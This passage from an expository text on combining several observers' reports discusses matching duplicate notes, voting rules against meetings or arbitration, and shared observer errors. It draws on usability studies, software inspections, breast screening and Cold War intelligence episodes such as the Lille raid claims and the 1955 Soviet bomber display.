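Law and Hvannberg suspected social pressure. The pairs tended to move to broad categories that could hold both partners' problems, which let them avoid arguing over whether two problems were similar. Severity ratings rose for about three in ten merged problems when students worked alone and about four in ten when they worked in pairs. Confidence that the problem was real rose for about 45 per cent of them in both settings.

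The comparison has a weakness, however, because the pairs would probably have merged more even with perfect judgment. Each pair was merging the lists of two people who had read the same reports, and such lists should contain many true duplicates, while a student working alone was merging problems that two different users had run into.

This difference also matters for severity. Students who had worked alone explained that a problem seemed worse once both users had run into it, which is reasonable. But when two evaluators have read about the same user, their notes describe one person's difficulty, and raising the severity because both noted it counts that difficulty twice.

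Later studies weaken the case against pairs. In *Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively* (2017), Hvannberg and Law repeated the experiment with eight students in the same order. The pairs again merged more, and this time they also discarded more. Their confidence rose considerably, but their severity ratings did not change significantly. *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined* (2020) reports a fairer test, in which 45 novices merged four lists into one, some alone and some with a partner. Neither the amount of merging nor its accuracy differed significantly. So working in pairs probably doesn't cause excessive merging by itself, but there is little sign that it helps, and it takes two people's time.

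The evidence on severity is mixed as well. Hvannberg and Law cite an opposite result from Morten Hertzum's team, in which groups of four or five evaluators discarded 17 per cent of the issues and downgraded another 34 per cent to minor. Individual ratings are also unreliable. Hertzum and colleagues studied 19 professionals and found that, of the problems several of them reported, between 24 and 30 per cent were rated critical by one person and minor by another. An average would hide that disagreement, so it seems better to keep each observer's rating under the merged entry.

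### One fighter and several gunners

On 9 October 1942 the US Eighth Air Force sent 108 heavy bombers to attack Lille, in occupied France. German fighters met them, and the bomber crews claimed to have put 102 of the fighters out of action. British intelligence believed that no more than 60 could have reached the bombers. The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, compares the American figures with German records.

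| | Destroyed | Probably destroyed | Damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reports | 56 | 26 | 20 | 102 |
| Revision by 24 October 1942 | 25 | 38 | 44 | 107 |
| Revision of January 1943 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 57 |
| German records | 1, possibly 2 | – | 0 | At most 2 |

According to the history, duplicate claims were the chief source of error. In a large formation, gunners on several bombers fired at the same fighter, and nobody could easily tell whose bullets had hit it. Each gunner who had fired from a reasonable distance was likely to claim it, so one real loss could become a dozen in the final report. Gunners received a decoration after their first success, which gave them little reason to doubt themselves. With correct matching, those dozen claims would have been counted as one loss with a dozen witnesses.

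The officers who questioned the crews were badly prepared for this. Their August 1942 training manual did not include the question of whether other bombers had been firing at the same fighter. It soon became one of the most important questions they asked.

The October revision more than halved the number of fighters destroyed, but the total across all categories rose. The officers had evidently moved many claims into weaker categories, and changing a duplicate claim from "destroyed" to "damaged" does not remove it. By then the public also had a figure of 48 destroyed from *U.S. BOMBERS' BIG RAID*, a news report sent from England the day after the attack.

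By the end of 1942, officers were commonly drawing a diagram of each combat that led to a claim. On 5 January 1943 the bomber command issued stricter rules. A fighter counted as destroyed if someone had seen it going down completely in flames, breaking up in the air, or losing a whole wing or tail. For single-engine fighters, seeing the pilot bail out was also enough. Flames from the engine alone were no longer enough. The command also promised to make every effort not to credit the same fighter to more than one gunner.

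Officers then applied these rules to every claim since the start of operations. The number counted as destroyed fell from 223 to 89, and the total in all three categories fell from 410 to 276. Moving a claim between categories doesn't change the total, so the officers must have dropped about a third of the claims as duplicates or as unfounded. The figures don't show how many they dropped for each reason.

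Claims remained far too high. After the attacks on Schweinfurt and Regensburg on 17 August 1943, American headquarters announced 307 fighters destroyed, only 20 of them by escorting fighters (Wanganui Chronicle, *RECORD U.S. "BAG"*, 1943). The American Air Museum's *VIII Bomber Command 84* reports that the gunners claimed 288 fighters but shot down 21, according to German records. The new rules probably helped less than hoped because they mostly concerned the evidence for each claim. Two gunners who see the same fighter lose a wing both meet the standard honestly. To recognise their claims as duplicates, an officer needs the time, position and direction of the attack, and few gunners could have given these reliably after a battle.

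### A procedure for matching

The British estimate was one useful warning for the Lille officers, because a force of 60 fighters cannot lose 102. An independent upper limit like this, or like the number of vehicles a barracks can hold, can reveal missed duplicates. It won't reveal wrong merges, because they lower the total, so the matcher has to guard against them from the start.

The rule for matching notes should be written before anyone begins matching. It names the unit, the features that have to agree and how closely. For vehicles at a parade it might read: "Two notes describe the same vehicle if they give the same type, places within 50 metres and times within five minutes, and no detail in one rules out the other. A difference in colour alone does not make them different vehicles." Requiring every detail to agree would count a vehicle twice if one observer mistook its colour, while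 requiring only the type to agree would count all the fuel trucks as one.

Two people should then apply the rule separately. The 87 notes in the running example form almost 2,500 pairs of notes by different observers, so the matchers will want to sort the notes by time and place and compare only those that are close together. They should check the observers' watches first, because a watch that is ten minutes slow will separate a series of notes from their duplicates.

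Afterwards the two matchers compare which notes they joined, since the totals can be equal by chance. A correct matching of the example joins 40 pairs of notes, one for each of the 19 items with two witnesses and three for each of the seven items with three. Two matchers could each join 40 pairs but have only 30 in common. Each would then have ten pairs that the other did not join, and these 20 are the ones to take back to the observers. The matcher should ask B where the truck stood and when. Asking "is this the truck that A saw?" would encourage B to rely on A's memory, which the separate accounts were meant to prevent.

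Every merged entry should keep the original notes under it, in the observers' own words:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Entry 17 | Radar van at the north gate, about 15.05 |
| Note by A, 15.04 | "Grey van with dish, north gate" |
| Note by B, 15.06 | "Radar vehicle by the gate" |
| Possible match, left apart: C, 15.20 | "Van with aerial, driving off" |
| Reason for the match | Same type and place, two minutes apart |

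Vague notes can link things that don't belong together. Suppose B had written only "a van". That would fit both A's grey van at the gate and a green van that C saw on the other side of the square. A matcher who joined B's note to each of them would wrongly record a single van seen by three witnesses. To prevent this, the matcher should add a note to a group only if it fits every note already there. If a note fits two groups equally well, the matcher can list it as a possible match under both and count it in neither.

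The matches also have to be easy to undo. If every note keeps its own number and the matches are stored in a separate list, an editor who later finds a photograph of two radar vans can split entry 17 without reconstructing anything and correct the number of witnesses. This isn't possible if the editor has blended the notes into a new sentence and thrown them away.

Doubtful matches will remain even then. While the report is in draft, it is usually safer to keep the entries separate and cross-reference them, because a later reader can still join two visible entries but can't recover one that a merge has hidden. This does not work for a total, because counting every doubtful pair as two items can turn two losses into 102 claims. If ten matches in the running example remain doubtful, the report should say that there are between 54 and 64 distinct items.

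## Choosing which reported items to keep: meeting, vote or arbiter

After correct matching, the list in the running example has 54 entries, of which 44 are real and 10 are false. The editor has to decide which entries to put in the report without knowing which are real. The editor can apply a fixed rule based on how many observers reported each entry, have the observers debate the entries in a meeting, or give the doubtful ones to an arbiter. Software companies and hospitals have tried all three methods, and researchers have counted what each keeps and loses.

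### Counting witnesses

Under the union rule, the editor keeps every item that at least one observer reported. Under the majority rule, the editor keeps items that more than half of the observers reported, which here means at least two of the three. Under unanimity, the editor keeps only items that all three reported.

| What goes into the report | Real items | False items | Completeness | Share of entries that are false |
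|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 44 | 10 | 88% | 19% |
| Majority | 25 | 1 | 50% | 4% |
| Unanimity | 6 | 1 | 12% | 14% |
| A's notes alone, for comparison | 30 | 4 | 60% | 12% |

The majority rule removes nine of the ten false items, but it also removes 19 real ones that only one observer reported. When three people independently notice 60, 50 and 40 per cent of what happens, only half of the real items are noticed by at least two of them, even if nobody is especially careless. The majority report is therefore less complete than A's notes alone.

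This happens whenever items are hard to notice. If three observers each notice an item with probability $p$, the chance that at least two of them do is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which is greater than $p$ only if $p$ is above one half. At 0.31, the average in Nielsen and Landauer's usability studies, a majority report by three evaluators would contain only 23 per cent of the problems, fewer than one evaluator finds alone. Majority voting works well when everyone answers the same yes-or-no question, but leaving an item out of one's notes is not a vote against it.

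Unanimity is worse than majority rule here. It drops another 19 real items and removes no more false ones, because all three observers reported the one false item that remains.

The choice between union and majority depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose leaving out a real item does the reader $M$ units of harm, and including a false one does $F$. Compared with the majority rule, the union rule adds 19 real items and 9 false ones, so it is better if $19M > 9F$, or if a false item does less than about 2.1 times as much harm as a missed one. The union rule usually suits someone looking for new types of missile, because checking a false lead takes an analyst an afternoon, while a missed missile may not appear again for a year. It may not suit someone adding up enemy losses, because planners will act on the total.

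The editor can apply the same test to each observer separately. Of the entries that only A reported, 9 out of 12 are real, compared with 6 out of 9 for B and 4 out of 7 for C. If a false item is one and a half times as bad as a missed one, the editor should keep A's and B's lone entries and drop C's. In practice the editor would have to estimate these shares, for instance by checking a sample of each observer's entries against photographs.

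Breast screening involves the same trade-off. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without knowing each other's opinion. The first reader's recalls for further tests found 616 cancers and produced 2,312 false alarms. Adding every woman whom only the second reader wanted to recall found 82 more cancers and produced 530 more false alarms. That is about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with just under four for the first reader, so the added recalls were less reliable. They may still have been worth making, depending on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to frighten a healthy woman.

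### What inspection meetings gain and lose

A meeting gain is a real item that someone first finds during the discussion, and a meeting loss is a real item that someone had noted beforehand but the team dropped. Researchers count both by comparing each person's list from before the meeting with the team's list afterwards.

Most of the evidence comes from software inspections, in which reviewers read a document or code for faults and then usually meet. In 1993 Lawrence Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories examined 20 inspections of software designs and found that about 5 per cent of the faults were first found at the meeting. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections at AT&T, the average was 33 per cent, but the figure was zero for many meetings and as high as 80 per cent for some.

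McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (1995), tried to explain the difference. They learned from AT&T that some developers searched for faults before the meeting, while others only familiarised themselves with the code and searched during the meeting. The second habit produces large meeting gains, so a large gain may just mean that people came unprepared. In the researchers' field notes, which covered 40 per cent of the code inspections, only 30 per cent of the meeting gains came during or straight after a visible group discussion. Much of the rest may have come from reviewers looking at the code a second time.

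This matters for observers of events, because they can't look again. A programmer at an inspection meeting can reread the code, but an attaché who has watched a parade has only his memory and his photographs. Observers therefore probably gain less from meeting than these figures suggest, unless they have a recording.

McCarthy and colleagues then tested whether a second individual search would do as well as a meeting. They put 21 graduate students into teams of three to find faults in two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. Every team had two sessions of up to two and a half hours. Some teams searched individually and then met, some only read in the first session and did all their searching at the meeting, and some searched individually twice and never met. The teams that never met found 46 per cent of the known faults. Those that searched individually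 and then met found 23 per cent, and those that searched only at the meeting found 19 per cent.

These averages exaggerate the difference, because four of the five results without a meeting came from the water-level document, where faults were easier to find. On that document alone the figures were 47, 29 and 38 per cent. The whole experiment produced only 13 team results. But Porter's later work supports the conclusion. In a summary on a University of Maryland web page, he reports that inspections without meetings also found more defects when he repeated the experiment with 27 professional developers. In about 3,000 industrial inspections, teams that skipped the meeting did as well as teams that held one.

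*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared inspection with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three. Inspection with meetings cost significantly more, and groups did not find significantly more defects when they met. But they reported significantly fewer false positives (items that were not defects), and participants preferred meeting.

The clearest measurement of losses comes from *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* (2002), in which Michael Halling and Stefan Biffl compared the defects that members of 31 teams found separately in a requirements document with those each team reported after its meeting. The nominal teams, formed by combining the members' separate lists, did significantly better than the interacting teams for every class of defect. *An Empirical Study on Groupware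 Support for Software Inspection Meetings* (2003), by Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl, reports that paper-based meetings in the same experiment lost an average of 32 per cent of the true defects and gained 23 per cent, a net loss of about 9 per cent. Results varied so widely between teams that some probably gained more defects than they lost.

However, a column in Communications of the ACM that surveys the research mentions one study in which inspections with a meeting did 30 per cent better than inspections without. The columnist still concluded that meetings are of dubious value, and that any team holding one should use it to report individual findings.

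### What speaks for a meeting

The comparison with nominal teams is slightly unfair to meetings. Nobody judges the entries on a nominal team's lists, so the team keeps every true item its members report but also every false one, including all ten in the running example. Johnson and Tjahjono's result and Porter's summary both indicate that meetings remove false reports, a benefit that a table of true defects found leaves out.

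Halling and Biffl also found that teams gained more when they put more effort into the meeting, and concluded that people need enough time to benefit from each other's ideas. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because teams that keep finding new defects have a reason to continue meeting.

A meeting's possible gain is also limited, because it can add only real items that every observer missed. In the running example there are six of these, while the meeting could lose any of the 44 that the observers noted. As the separate notes get better, there is less reason to meet to find more items, and the meeting's value depends more on how well it separates real items from false ones.

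### Items that only one person knows about

Suppose three people watch a barracks. All of them note that the gates were shut and the trucks stood in their usual places, so they agree that nothing unusual happened. But only A saw that the fuel store was open late, only B saw a large delivery of rations, and only C noticed that the buses for soldiers going on leave didn't run. Although each of these facts looks trivial by itself, together they suggest that the unit is getting ready to move.

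Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a situation in which the facts that everyone in a group knows favour one conclusion, but facts scattered among its members favour a better one. Groups tend to miss the better conclusion because they discuss the facts they all know more than those only one member knows.

This is partly because an item with more witnesses has more chances to be mentioned. If each observer mentions any given note with a probability of one half, an item with three witnesses comes up in the discussion seven times out of eight, and an item with one witness only half the time. In the running example, about 14 of the 28 single-witness entries would never come up, even if no observer was shy and nobody doubted the entries.

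The inspection studies fit this pattern. In *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio (2001) had more than a hundred undergraduates inspect requirements documents. Meeting losses outnumbered gains, and most of the lost defects had been found by only one inspector. That could just mean that most defects had a single finder to begin with. Halling and Biffl's result is stronger evidence because they showed that the chance of losing a given defect fell as the number of inspectors who had found it rose.

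A team can lose such an item because nobody brings it up or because the others don't believe it. An agenda that lists every item solves the first problem, but the second calls for a rule on what counts as a good reason to drop one.

### Voting first and discussing only the disputes

Grünbacher and colleagues tested a meeting of this kind with 37 computer science students in seven teams. The students had searched a 47-page requirements document for defects. Each student first rated every reported defect alone, from 1 (not a defect) to 5 (a major defect). Software then showed where the ratings differed, and the team discussed only those reports.

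On average the teams lost 2.7 per cent of the true defects, and four of the seven lost none. The earlier paper-based meetings lost 32 per cent. The figures are not quite comparable, because the earlier teams also had to look for new defects while they met, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The later meetings also took less effort, averaging 100 minutes compared with 293.

However, the teams lost few true defects partly because they discarded few items overall, removing only about 15 per cent of the false positives. The team that removed the most false positives, 30 per cent, also lost the most true defects, nearly 16 per cent.

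The researchers also tried skipping the discussion and dropping every report whose average rating fell below a threshold. This reduced the effort to 80 minutes, and the results were about as good as those of the meetings. A higher threshold removed more false positives but also more true defects, so someone still had to decide how to weigh the two. Grünbacher and colleagues thought losing a true defect usually costs considerably more than keeping a false positive.

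If observers of an event use this method, their ballot needs an answer such as "I could not have seen this", which the editor leaves out of the average. Every student could look up the disputed passage before rating it, but an observer who was standing on the other side of the square has no basis for a rating.

### Two readers and an arbiter

Radiologists often face this problem because, in many screening programmes, two of them read each image. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes several ways to combine the two readings. Under the "or" rule, another name for the union rule, one positive reading is enough. Under consensus, the two readers settle their differences by talking. Under arbitration, a third reader looks at the specific disagreement and decides. In another version, the third reader gives an opinion without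 knowing what the dispute is about, and that opinion is the casting vote.

Geijer and Geijer's review includes a Dutch study of 100 chest X-rays that compared reading separately with reading together. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom readers flag, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom they clear.

| Who read the X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 33% | 92% |
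| Two separately, either one counts | 46% | 87% |
| Two together | 37% | 92% |

When the two radiologists sat together, the second added very little. When they read separately, they found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Even then, they fell short of the 55 per cent they would have reached if their errors had been fully independent, presumably because both tended to miss the same faint tumours.

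*Arbitration and Consensus in a National Breast Screening Program* (Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues, 2007) reports on 128,569 first screenings at one centre in Ireland between 2000 and 2005. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if only one wanted to recall the woman, the case went to arbitration. This happened in 1,351 cases, about 1 per cent. After arbitration, 617 of these women were recalled, and 72 of them had cancer. The other 734 returned to routine screening, and nine were later found to have cancer.

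From these figures one can work out how three rules would have performed on the same women:

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Recall only if both readers want it | 3.9% | 6.90 |
| Send disagreements to arbitration | 4.4% | 7.46 |
| Recall if either reader wants it | 5.0% | 7.53 |

Among the disputed cases, arbitration recalled 72 of the 81 women known to have cancer and spared 725 women without cancer a recall, about 57 per cent of the women without cancer in that group. It avoided roughly 80 unnecessary recalls for each cancer diagnosis it delayed. Recalling every disputed case would have found at most nine more cancers, and some of those may not have been visible yet.

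Nuala Healy and colleagues later studied 187,333 screenings carried out at a Dublin centre in the same programme from 2010 to 2014. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that the readers disagreed in 1.3 per cent of cases, which went to a meeting of three to five radiologists. The meeting recalled 40 per cent of these women, and 108 of those recalled had cancer, which was 9.4 per cent of all the cancers diagnosed. Women recalled by the meeting made up 13.5 per cent of everyone who came for further assessment, which implies an overall recall rate of around 4 per cent. Recalling every disputed case would have raised that rate by about 0.8 of a percentage point, or some 1,500 women. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'* reports eight missed interval cancers, which appear between two screening rounds,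 but the centre had documented interval cancers poorly, so the true number may be higher.

British figures reported by Diagnostic Imaging cover 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76 per cent of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19 per cent. After arbitration the rate was 4.08 per cent, lower than with a single reader, even though the second readers found 627 cancers that the first readers had missed. Those extra cancers were smaller on average and more often at an early stage. Items that only one observer reports may also be less important on average, since big things are easier to see, but the report's reader is least likely to hear about them from anyone else.

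Cases that a meeting dismisses carry more risk than cases nobody questioned. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) covers 487,118 women in a Norwegian programme. For 23 per cent of the cancers found at screening, only one of the two readers had flagged the mammogram. Women whose disputed mammograms were dismissed at the consensus meeting had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings) as women whom both readers had cleared. A dropped item is therefore still weak evidence that something was there, and it makes sense to keep a record of it.

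Arbitration seems to work better in screening than meetings do in software, probably because the radiologists have already committed to separate judgments, discuss about one case in a hundred, answer a narrow question, and can all still examine the image. Observers of an event can meet the first three conditions, but they can meet the last only for items that someone photographed or recorded.

It is less clear who should settle disputes. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, in *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, screened 601 publications on breast screening, kept 26, and found little evidence or guidance on how best to use either method. In a 1978 study in Geijer and Geijer's review, eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays independently, and researchers combined their readings in various ways. A casting vote by a third reader who didn't know what the dispute was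 about worked best overall and reduced errors by 37 per cent.

One reason to hide who reported each item is that people may defer to more senior colleagues. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who was more experienced than they were. It found no harm to screening results. In a small team merging notes, however, the same deference could remove most of what the newest member saw.

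### How often experts agree

Onega, Anderson and colleagues (2013) asked three expert radiologists to separately assess 314 screening examinations, 143 of them from women with cancer. All three agreed on recall and on the location of the lesion in only 55.2 per cent of the cancer cases, while at least two agreed in 95.1 per cent.

The second figure is high partly because at least two out of three people always agree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a woman, so only disagreement about the location could bring it below 100 per cent. Both figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. Still, they show that requiring unanimity would leave nearly half of the cancer cases without an agreed answer, even when experts look at the same picture. Onega and colleagues recommended using at least three independent experts, followed by a consensus, to set the standard answers for test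 images.

### Reading only in consensus

In some studies, readers skip the separate readings and look at the material together from the start. Obuchowski (1996) reviewed 29 multi-reader studies published in a leading radiology journal in early 1995. In 13 of them, the readers interpreted the images only "in consensus", and the articles often did not explain how they reached it.

The objection is that nobody can assess how much the readers vary unless they first read separately. *Are two readers more reliable than one?*, a study of neck ligaments on MRI scans, makes this point. Its two readers interpreted all the images independently before resolving their disagreements, and their combined reading was more reproducible than the expert's alone.

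If A, B and C had handed in a single agreed list of 45 entries, the editor would not know whether all three saw the radar van or one saw it and the other two deferred. The editor also couldn't estimate how many items everyone missed, because Nielsen and Landauer's method requires a record of what each observer found independently. And if a photograph later proved an entry wrong, nobody would know whose other entries to check.

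### A procedure for disputed items

The observers keep their separate lists, and the editor sends only the disputed entries to the meeting. An entry is disputed if it has only one witness, if two notes about it contradict each other, or if an observer objects to it. In the running example, 28 of the 54 entries are disputed, so at three minutes each the meeting takes 84 minutes instead of 162.

1. Before the meeting, each observer marks every disputed entry alone as "I believe it", "I doubt it" or "I could not have seen it".
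2. At the meeting, the group takes every disputed entry in turn, and the observer who noted it speaks first. The others then say where they were standing and what they were looking at.
3. The group keeps the entry, keeps it with the remark "one observer", or drops it. If they can't agree, an arbiter who was not at the meeting reads the notes without the observers' names and decides.
4. The editor writes down a reason for every entry the group drops and stores the entry with its original note.

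The second step matters because other observers' silence counts against an item only if they would probably have noticed it. A noted 30 real items, plus three false ones that nobody else noted. B misses half of real items and C misses 60 per cent, so both would miss about nine of A's 30, and an item noted only by A is three times as likely to be real as false. If B and C had stood next to A with a clear view and each noticed nine real items in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred, or 0.3 of A's 30. With the same three false entries, an item noted only by A would then be ten times as likely to be false as real.

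"Nobody else saw it" is therefore not a sufficient reason for dropping something. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Noted by | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23. Fourth launcher, 15.10 | C | Dropped | B's photograph of the whole column at 15.10 shows three |
| 31. Fuel truck behind the barracks | A | Kept, "one observer" | B and C were on the other side of the building |
| 40. Officers leaving early | B | Dropped | B withdrew it after recognising them as theatre staff in costume |

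An editor can keep an item and mark it "one observer" to show readers how well supported it is, whereas a radiologist in a screening programme must either recall a woman or not. A marked item does less harm if it is false, which favours keeping more items. The remark doesn't help with totals, where an item either counts or doesn't.

If the observers judged their 28 disputed entries as well as the Irish radiologists in Shaw's study judged theirs, they would keep about 17 of the 19 real items and drop about 5 of the 9 false ones. The report would have 42 real items and 5 false ones, compared with 44 and 10 under the union rule and 25 and 1 under the majority rule. This estimate is optimistic because the radiologists could look at the image again.

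The record of reasons also helps the editor notice when a meeting has gone badly. If most of the dropped entries came from one observer, that person may have been careless, or the others may have overruled them for being the most junior. If the group dropped nothing, the meeting took an extra hour and a half and still produced a union report. The editor can also check a few dropped entries against photographs that nobody used in the meeting. If several are real, the group should review the rest of the dropped entries before anyone signs the report.

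## Errors and omissions that all observers share

All three observers in the running example noted the same false item. Every rule for choosing entries keeps it, because all three observers reported it. The meeting would not discuss it, since nobody contradicts or objects to it. Merging also cannot recover the six real items that nobody noted, because the list has no entry for anyone to discuss. Matching, voting and discussion all work on differences between the observers' notes, and the notes do not differ on any of these seven items.

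A shared error is a mistake that several observers make for the same reason. Suppose A, B and C look carefully at a plywood model of a radar van and honestly report a radar van. A fourth observer on the same pavement would report one too, and the false entry would look better supported.

### Why averaging keeps what the errors have in common

Suppose 1,000 soldiers stand in a square and haze makes every observer's estimate 100 too low. Observers also make their own errors: A guesses 60 too high, B 20 too low and C 40 too low. They report 960, 880 and 860, which average 900. The individual errors cancel out, but the error from the haze remains. More observers would tend to keep the average near 900 rather than bring it closer to 1,000.

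How much several partly dependent observers are worth follows from the variance of their average. Assume that $n$ observers are equally precise, so each one's error has the same variance $\sigma^2$. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two observers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors contains $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, which average $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

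$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

The average of $k$ fully independent observers has the variance $\sigma^2/k$. The two are equal when

$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

This $k$ is the effective number of observers. With three observers and a correlation $r$ of 0.5, it is 3/2, or 1.5. With ten observers it is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As $n$ grows, $k$ approaches $1/r$ but never reaches it, so at a correlation of 0.5 any number of observers is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

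| Correlation between errors | 3 observers | 10 observers | 100 observers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If one observer's estimate of the number of soldiers is typically off by 100, the average of three observers' estimates is typically off by 58 when their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of three estimates is typically off by 82 and the average of ten by 74.

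In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler studied a more general form of this problem and showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly, and that even a great many sources may leave a decision-maker well short of perfect information. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) aimed to give readers an intuition for Clemen and Winkler's result.

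In practice, the editor doesn't know $r$ and can't estimate it from the notes on one event, because observers whose estimates lie close together may all be nearly right or may all be wrong by the same amount. The spread between 960, 880 and 860 reflects only the individual errors, not the haze. Estimating the correlation requires comparing the same observers' earlier reports with true numbers that later became known. Without such a record, the editor can at least try a few values. A conclusion that needs three independent observers is already doubtful at a correlation of 0.2, where three observers are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones.

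The formula applies to estimates of a quantity, but shared omissions affect lists of items in a similar way. A, B and C, working independently, together miss 12 per cent of the real items, or 6 out of 50. If smoke hides a fifth of the items from all three, but each is more alert to the rest and so notices as many items overall as before, together they miss about 24 per cent, or 12 out of 50. Each observer still looks as competent as before, and adding more observers in the same smoke cannot bring the loss below 20 per cent.

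### The same staged view: bombers over Moscow in 1955

Observers at a parade see what the host decides to show them. According to an often repeated story, the Soviet air force used its Aviation Day show on 3 July 1955 to make its bomber fleet look larger. Heavy bombers flew past the stands, turned back out of sight and flew past again, so Western observers counted the same aircraft several times. Every observer in the stands would have made the same mistake, so combining reports from ten attachés would not have produced a more accurate count than one report.

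Versions of the story give different numbers. Michael Krepon writes in *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that the same ten BISON and BEAR bombers flew over six times, and that people then extrapolated Soviet production from a sighting of 60. In another common version, ten BISONs passed once and then returned with eight more. Pedlow and Welzenbach mention reported sightings of more than 30 BISONs over the spring and summer of 1955 in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (1992), the CIA's history of the U-2, and attribute them all to one group of ten that circled during an air show.

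Pedlow and Welzenbach give no direct source for their claim that the bombers circled. Their nearest footnote cites two magazine articles from May 1955, which cannot describe a show held in July. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* is more careful, saying that the American alarm over Soviet bombers was "subsequently attributed" to a deception at the show and that the aircraft "appear to have been" the same ten.

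Reports from the time give a different account. The day after the show, CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1955) reported 12 BISONs and 7 BEARs among more than 400 aircraft. It also reported that the new types had appeared in no larger numbers than during practice flights earlier that year.

Western officials had watched those practice flights closely. CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1955) reported on 24 April that they had seen eight heavy jet bombers three days earlier, two flying singly and six behind them in two V-formations. By 5 May, photographs had shown that at least 13 had flown, according to CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council. If the Soviets had 13 BISONs in the spring, they could show 12 in July without flying any past twice.

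The alarm also began before the July show. The briefing of 5 May already put the Soviet heavy bomber programme a good bit ahead of the American one, and the Air Force was making new calculations. Later that month, a newspaper story held in New Zealand's Papers Past archive quoted the American general Burgess on the new bombers observers had seen in the spring.

It is well established that Western observers saw about a dozen BISONs in 1955 and that Washington greatly overestimated the fleet. The circling is poorly documented. It may have happened, but the CIA's count of 12 makes it unlikely that it misled the agency's observers. Nor can the circling explain estimates that officials had begun to raise in May.

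Even if every bomber passed only once, however, the observers all saw the same staged display. They could not tell whether they were seeing a small part of a large fleet or nearly all of a small one. That spring, photographs from the ground raised the number of known BISONs from 10 to at least 13. The new count was probably correct, and it made the alarm worse. A camera beside an observer can correct the observer's count, but it records the same display.

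The correction came from photographs of places that the Soviets had not prepared for visitors. In July 1956, U-2 aircraft flew over the Soviet Union five times. Pedlow and Welzenbach report that the flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no BISONs at any of them, although the Air Force had claimed that there were almost 100. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52 bombers.

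The U-2 evidence had gaps too. The photographs covered only nine bases, and an aircraft absent on the day of the flight could have been somewhere else. They made a fleet of 100 very hard to believe but didn't give an exact number. Analysts still had to work from the deliveries they could observe, and CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, written after April 1957, advised treating the resulting figures as minimums. It also mentioned inconclusive signs that one factory was building BISONs faster.

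Secrecy made the correction less convincing to people outside the programme. When the CIA presented lower production figures in November 1956, it could not reveal that they came from the U-2. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction so that it could spend less on defence. They could not know that the new figures came from an independent source.

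An editor can also suspect a shared error where there may be none. In the spring of 1957, observers at the twelfth rehearsal for the May Day fly-past thought they saw a BISON with a tail boom for refuelling other aircraft. None of the BISONs on May Day had one, so an American official concluded in the National Security Archive's *Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) that the observers "must have been mistaken". This doesn't follow, because the Soviets could have left that aircraft out of the parade. The observers may well have been wrong, but showing it would have required a photograph of the rehearsal.

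### The same blind spot: the missile in its container

On 9 May 1965, one of the new missiles in the Moscow parade travelled inside a closed container on a large tracked vehicle that could also raise and launch it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which provides intelligence to the American armed forces, analysed photographs of the parade in its bulletin of 17 May (DIA 1965). The container was about 40 feet long and had a cover some five feet wide at the back, from which four nozzles protruded. The analysts could not determine the missile's size or configuration because it "was not visible".

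None of the attachés on the route could show whether the missile inside the container had one stage or two. More photographs could improve the measurement of the container, perhaps from 40 feet to 39, but not resolve this. The missile's range depended heavily on the number of stages. DIA estimated the range at 300 to 800 nautical miles for a missile with two stages, which its analysts thought more reasonable, and at less than 300 for one with a single stage.

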